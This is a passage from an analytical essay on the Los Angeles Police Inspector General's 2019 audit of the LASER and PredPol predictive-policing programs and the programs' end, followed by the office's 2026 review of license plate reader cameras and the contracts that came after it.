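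The analyst was also a fairly weak benchmark. LAPD analysts worked mainly from maps of the past week's crimes, and the one in Southwest did no better than a simple seven-day count. The algorithm used a year of data and often selected the same places, with 62 percent of its boxes still in use 30 days later. Comparing it with a plain map of the past year's crimes would have been a harder test of whether the aftershock formula improved its predictions.

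The trial's best-known result is that patrols using the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4 percent. That figure comes from the relationship between crime and the time officers spent in the boxes. The trial randomized which map officers used but not how long they stayed, and officers have more time to spare on quiet days. Some of the apparent benefit could therefore come from low crime leading to more patrol.

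Comparing the two maps helps account for quiet days, which would affect both. On analyst days the estimated reduction was 3.5 percent, which was not statistically significant. Smith reported that the algorithm's effect was twice as large. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that summarizes evaluations, lists the difference as statistically significant. But Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, acknowledge that the estimates are too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did. Smith cited this paper for its findings on race but left out this warning.

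### Arrests by race

In the same paper, Brantingham and colleagues used the trial to look for racial bias. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when officers had the algorithm's map and days when they had an analyst's. This held both across whole Areas and inside the boxes. Arrests were about twice as common in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts' boxes, which the researchers attributed to more crime in the algorithm's boxes.

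This is useful evidence that replacing the analysts with an algorithm did not make arrests more unequal. It cannot show that either method was fair, because both might have sent officers to the same kinds of neighborhoods. The researchers also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, which were central to the coalition's complaint.

An earlier simulation, using drug arrests in Oakland, had shown how an algorithm like PredPol's could keep sending police back to places they already patrolled heavily. This was less likely in Los Angeles because the LAPD fed PredPol reports of burglary and vehicle crime, which mostly come from victims and so depend less on where officers patrol. Brantingham and colleagues accepted that a feedback loop was still possible, but one that would send police back to places where residents called them.

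### The UCLA letter

Both PredPol studies had authors with a stake in the result. Jeff Brantingham and George Mohler, who worked on both, were co-founders and directors of PredPol, according to a note in the published article by Brantingham and colleagues. Two of their co-authors on the 2015 trial worked for the police forces that took part.

On April 2, 2019, three weeks after Smith presented his audit, 68 UCLA students and academics wrote to the Police Commission about this research. Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools* reports that graduate students read from the letter at the commissioners' meeting a week later. They asked the commissioners to reject the studies, arguing that Brantingham could not objectively evaluate a product he had helped create. They also said the LAPD had paid him. By October, more than 450 academics were challenging the "ethics and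 merits" of his work, according to the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Demand Letter to the LA Police Commission*.

Brantingham answered some of the criticism in an opinion column, the Daily Bruin's *Predictive policing algorithm perpetuates racial profiling by LAPD* (2019). He said that police had a responsibility to address crime where it was highest, and that the algorithm did not change how many officers patrolled a community on a given day. But PredPol was meant to change where those officers went within an Area, so a block could get more police even if the Area did not. Neither reply addressed the conflict of interest.

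His colleague Andrea Bertozzi (2019), in *Public perception of predictive policing is wrong, it can help reduce crime*, defended the trial as rigorous and peer-reviewed, and invited critics to read it. Bertozzi was one of the trial's authors and disclosed that she had invested in PredPol. The trial's random assignment and published methods offer some protection against bias and let outsiders find its weaknesses, but they don't replace a repeat by people with nothing to gain. Smith recommended that the LAPD look for independent evaluations of all its data-driven programs.

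## What followed, and the audit as a model of accountability

### The twelve recommendations

Smith ended his audit with twelve recommendations but did not advise the LAPD to stop using either program. Six covered lists of people and applied only if the department kept using such lists. In the other six, three on locations and three on reporting, he assumed that the patrol zones and PredPol would continue.

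The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General recommended that any future list follow written rules approved by the commissioners. The rules would set out the program's goals, the crimes it targeted, how analysts should choose people and when a person should come off the list. Areas would no longer have to name a minimum number of people. The LAPD would notify everyone it selected and let them appeal, and the rules could limit how often officers contacted them. The remaining recommendations on lists covered record-keeping, training, central oversight and legal approval of the bulletins and letters.

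These changes would have fixed most of the faults that Smith found in LASER. He also suggested, as one option, listing only high-risk parolees and probationers whose terms of release allow police to search them. That would have narrowed the list and given officers clearer legal authority. But the coalition had argued that parole status is a proxy for race, and this approach would have made parole or probation a requirement for being listed, rather than a factor worth five points.

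Smith asked for written rules on how to choose zones and Anchor Points and what officers should do there. He also asked the LAPD to keep police facilities out of the zones and PredPol boxes, and to resolve the mismatch between the two systems that measured PredPol patrols. He didn't ask the LAPD to check whether PredPol's boxes predicted crime, or to compare the racial makeup of the chosen places with that of the rest of the city.

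On reporting, the Inspector General recommended publishing statistics regularly, seeking independent evaluators, and having the LAPD "consider" asking the public and the Commission for their views before it introduced or significantly changed a program.

### The hearings and the end of LASER

Smith presented the audit on March 12, 2019. The commissioners took no action and allowed two weeks for public comment, MyNewsLA reported. Michel Moore had been chief for less than a year and was known in the department as an expert on crime statistics. He welcomed the recommendations and said that data-driven strategies improved policing but that "there's a limit to what data can do".

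On April 5 Moore sent the commissioners a five-page memo ending the Chronic Offender Bulletins, which the LAPD had stopped issuing the previous August. Officers would instead pay closer attention to people recently released from custody and people who had committed similar crimes before, according to Government Technology's *LAPD to Halt Some Data Programs After Critical Audit*, a reprinted Los Angeles Times article. Moore also promised each of the four police bureaus a "precision policing" manual that would incorporate Smith's recommendations. He planned to rework the location programs, and MyNewsLA reported that he was exploring "micro" hot spots of about 500 by 500 feet, which was already the size of PredPol's boxes.

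The commissioners discussed the memo on April 9. Moore told them the bulletins had not produced good enough results to justify keeping them, given the criticism and the doubts about whether "the underlying algorithm truly was fair and unbiased". The algorithm he referred to was a five-part points system. Analysts added up the points themselves, and some Areas ignored the system.

Commissioner Dale Bonner then asked whether it would do any harm to suspend the location programs until the LAPD had evaluated them. "Why not push the pause button?" he said. Moore replied that eliminating PredPol would "disadvantage" officers, and asked, "If not this, then what?" Bonner compared Moore's approach to "working on your car as it drives down the highway," Courthouse News reported.

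Moore wanted to keep the programs running while he improved them, even though nobody knew whether they worked, whereas Bonner's question implied that the department should show a benefit first. Moore argued that the programs had led to the lowest crime rates in years, but Smith had warned against drawing strong conclusions from the same kind of statistics.

Smith's figures also suggest that the LAPD would have lost little by pausing PredPol. In January 2019, patrol cars spent an average of only about two hours a day in each Area's PredPol boxes. A pause in only some Areas could even have given the LAPD the comparison group that Smith lacked.

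The commissioners told the department to report back on how it would change its use of PredPol, but they did not order a pause. The next day, Moore and other police leaders ended the rest of LASER, including the zones. LAPD spokesman Josh Rubenstein said of the data, "It was inconsistent. We're pulling back." Commissioner Shane Murphy Goldsmith called the decision a "recognition that the programs have eroded public trust", according to *LAPD Pulls Plug on Another Data-Driven Crime Program*, which Government Technology reprinted from the Los Angeles Times.

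So the LAPD went further than Smith had recommended. He had found the inconsistent data that Rubenstein gave as the reason, but had recommended fixing it. The timing suggests that the hearing changed the department's plans, since Moore was still planning to rework the zones on April 5. Rubenstein also said that police leaders had recognized the concerns that commissioners and the public raised.

### PredPol's last year

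PredPol lasted another year. On October 15, 2019, the LAPD announced that a new unit would oversee its data programs, and that the department would consult community groups before starting new ones and report periodically on the people and places it targeted. These changes followed Smith's recommendations on reporting and consultation. But the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD changing controversial program that uses data* lists no independent evaluation among the changes. Officers would also stop logging their time in PredPol boxes. This would eliminate the entries behind one of the two sets of patrol figures that Smith had asked the department to reconcile.

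Commissioner Sandra Figueroa-Villa stepped out before the discussion. Her nonprofit had accepted $7,500 from PredPol in 2014, when the company was trying to expand within the LAPD, and she had not disclosed the donation at earlier meetings. She said she had taken the money at the request of Mayor Eric Garcetti. Protesters then disrupted the meeting, and the room emptied only after an officer declared an unlawful assembly. The commissioners approved the changes 3–0 without the public present. Their president, Eileen Decker, asked Smith to keep monitoring PredPol for disproportionate effects on communities.

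Hamid Khan of the coalition told the crowd that the LAPD was "sanitizing" its programs by dropping words like "dosage". In March 2020 Khan wrote to the commissioners again to demand an end to PredPol. He pointed out that Jamie McBride, of the police officers' union, had told a television station that predictive policing didn't work.

The LAPD dropped PredPol in April 2020. Moore blamed financial pressure from the Covid-19 pandemic, which is hard to reconcile with Smith's statement a year earlier that the company provided the software for free. The LAPD may have saved some money, because it paid to maintain a Palantir dashboard for PredPol, and PredPol may have been planning to charge for the software. But Moore could end the program for financial reasons without conceding that it was ineffective or unfair.

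### The coalition's response and the successor policy

The coalition had never wanted better rules for these programs. MuckRock reported that it responded to the audit by telling the LAPD to stop trying to "reform" them, arguing that reform made harmful programs look legitimate. Jamie Garcia objected that the audit ignored the harm to people's rights and did not mention the community's request for an investigation. She was right that the audit left out the request. Smith's introduction names the coalition as a presenter at the July 2018 meeting but attributes the audit only to the Commission's motion.

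The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition also wrote a longer reply, *The People's Response*, and drew on it in its *Letter to LAPC Regarding Data-Informed Community Policing* (2020). In the letter, the coalition reports that the LAPD's hot spots in 2015 and 2018 lay around the borders of Skid Row but never inside it, and interprets this as a way of confining Skid Row's residents. Smith did not compare hot spots with neighborhood boundaries, though doing so would have been useful. Still, the pattern does not establish a motive, because hot spots follow reported crime, and people living on the street may report less crime or own fewer cars that could be stolen.

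More seriously, the letter says that LAPD officers killed 13 people between March and October 2016, and links eight of the killings to a LASER operations center "and/or" gang suppression. Because the eight combines the two, it doesn't show how many deaths were connected to LASER. Smith's audit doesn't show this either, because he looked for uses of force against people on the Chronic Offender list, not against everyone in the zones.

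In the month that PredPol ended, the LAPD launched a policy called Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing, according to the coalition's report excerpted in Black Agenda Report's *Automating Banishment* (2022). The coalition says the policy continues the old programs under new names. It says police now track people who are on parole or probation or who have outstanding warrants or past convictions, and that the guidebook replaces the term "hot spots" with "micro geographic locations".

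There is good reason to see continuity, because Moore's April 2019 memo had already proposed smaller hot spots and closer attention to people leaving custody. But the coalition's letter does not describe a points system or a quota of 12 names for each Area, so the LAPD may have dropped two of the main features that made the Chronic Offender list arbitrary.

The coalition would still object to the policy, because it wants the LAPD to end all policing that targets particular people or places. Moore thought the city needed location-based strategies to keep residents safe, and he rejected the claim that PredPol unfairly targeted Black and Latino neighborhoods. Better data could help settle whether a program reduces crime or whom it affects, but not whether police should be allowed to single people out for what they might do, which was the coalition's main objection.

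### What made the audit effective, and what limited it

Smith's greatest advantage was his access to records. The coalition had to sue for basic documents, while Smith's staff could open the Chronic Offender database and download the patrol data. This let them find problems that no outsider could have seen, such as the parked cars that inflated the dosage figures. Because he published the results, the public learned how Areas had run LASER and that the LAPD had quietly frozen the list.

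His independence from the chief also mattered, but he still worked for the Commission, the board responsible for the LAPD while these programs grew. Figueroa-Villa's undisclosed donation shows that a civilian board can have conflicts of interest too.

The audit would probably have achieved much less without outside pressure. Public criticism had led Moore to freeze the Chronic Offender list months before Smith published anything. The commissioners ordered the audit after the coalition asked for one, and they questioned Moore in public the day before he ended the rest of LASER. A city that copied Smith's methods but had no organized critics, or no board willing to challenge its police chief, could easily produce a careful report that nobody acted on.

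The audit's most obvious weakness was that it came too late to collect the data a good evaluation needed. Both programs had been running for more than seven years when Smith reported. The LAPD could have recorded when people joined and left the list, or introduced LASER in randomly chosen Areas first. Smith could not recreate the missing records, only recommend keeping better ones. He also relied heavily on what officers had written down, and could not make the department follow his advice.

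Relatively few people seem to have held the audit up as a model for other cities. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who has written a book on policing data, came closest. Government Technology reported that he credited the audit with exposing problems and called for annual audits of the programs. In the same article, Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, said that Smith's findings mirrored suspicions that police target specific communities. But Smith had found that the list's racial makeup roughly matched that of people arrested for violent crime. The audit gives much better support to Richardson's other point, that "none of this is standardized".

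### The 2026 review of license plate readers

In July 2026 the same office, by then led by Inspector General Matthew Barragan, published a review of another police technology, cameras that read license plates and alert officers when a plate is on a "hot list" of wanted vehicles. *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covers August and September 2025, when the LAPD's cameras read plates about 210 million times. Barragan could analyze alerts only from the roughly 1,500 Axon cameras inside patrol cars. Alerts from another 140 cameras on car roofs left no record of what officers did.

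| Result of in-car alerts, August–September 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Different license plates that set off an alert | 5,911 |
| Alerts with no action recorded | 4,575 |
| Stolen vehicles recovered | 337 |
| Vehicles that turned out not to be stolen | 161 |
| Stops that led to an arrest | 68 |
| Pursuits | 9 |

There was roughly one alert about a vehicle that wasn't stolen for every two stolen vehicles that police recovered. The camera had read the plate correctly in those 161 cases. One likely cause is that a plate can stay on the hot list after police have recovered the car.

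A mistake like this can be dangerous, because officers used "high-risk" tactics, which generally include drawing their guns, in 46 of the 68 stops that led to an arrest. But Barragan's staff watched body-camera video only for stops that ended in an arrest, so the review does not show how many drivers of cars that weren't stolen faced the same tactics. Smith's audit had a similar gap, because it had more information about police activity than about the people subjected to it.

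The records were poor again. Officers could choose only one outcome for each alert, and if they chose nothing, the system recorded "no action taken". Barragan found 1,182 alerts where the recorded action did not match what had happened, often because several cars had responded to the same incident. He warned that his figures were not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did.

The review's findings on who controlled the data were more troubling. Flock Safety, another camera company, ran the application that officers used to search Axon's plate records, but the LAPD had no written agreement on how Flock had to protect them. A 2023 agreement covering Flock's own cameras let the company use the recordings for any purpose. California's State Auditor had told the LAPD in 2020 to put data safeguards into its contracts with plate-reader companies. Six years later Barragan was still asking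 for them, which shows that a recommendation can achieve little when nobody has to act on it.

Barragan also cited an audit that police in Mountain View, California, did of their own Flock searches. It found terms such as "ICE" and "immigration", suggesting that officers had searched on behalf of federal agencies. The LAPD's technology bureau looked for the same terms in July 2025 and found none. That is only mildly reassuring, because officers type their reasons into a free-text box and could leave those words out.

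Barragan's main recommendation went further than anything in the 2019 audit. He told the LAPD to stop installing new cameras and signing new contracts until the public had given its views and the department had reassessed its vendors and data practices. He also wanted the commissioners to approve every agreement with a plate-reader company, including those that involved no payment. A similar rule for predictive software would have covered PredPol, which the LAPD was getting for free.

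The LAPD let its Flock agreement lapse and suspended 138 cameras. Biometric Update's *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight* gives the expiry date as July 11, but according to Barragan's review, the agreement ran only until June. MyNewsLA's *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026) reports that the commissioners approved the recommended suspension on July 14. Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune that police officials at the same meeting said they were negotiating a new agreement with Flock. Barragan's office held an online session for public comment on July 30.

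On September 22, ten weeks after backing the suspension, the commissioners voted 3–0 for a ten-year, $235 million contract with Axon. MyNewsLA's *LA Council to Review New Police License Plate Camera Contracts* (2026) reports that the contract would provide more than 1,600 patrol-car cameras with plate readers, and software that drafts police reports from body-camera recordings. The commissioners separately approved a free three-month trial of Axon cameras on streetlights. The LAPD said it had strengthened its rules on keeping and sharing data, and the public had been able to comment. But some City Council members wanted more safeguards, and the council took up the trial for review.

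Councilman Hugo Soto-Martinez wanted an independent audit of how the LAPD and outside agencies had used plate-reader data before the streetlight cameras went up. On October 27 the council voted 9–6 to send the trial back to the commissioners, but that required ten votes, so the trial could go ahead in the west San Fernando Valley. According to MyNewsLA's *Divided Council Approves License Plate-Reader Pilot Program for LA* (2026), Councilman John Lee, who supported the trial, asked the commissioners to audit its results and check that safeguards were in place before any expansion.
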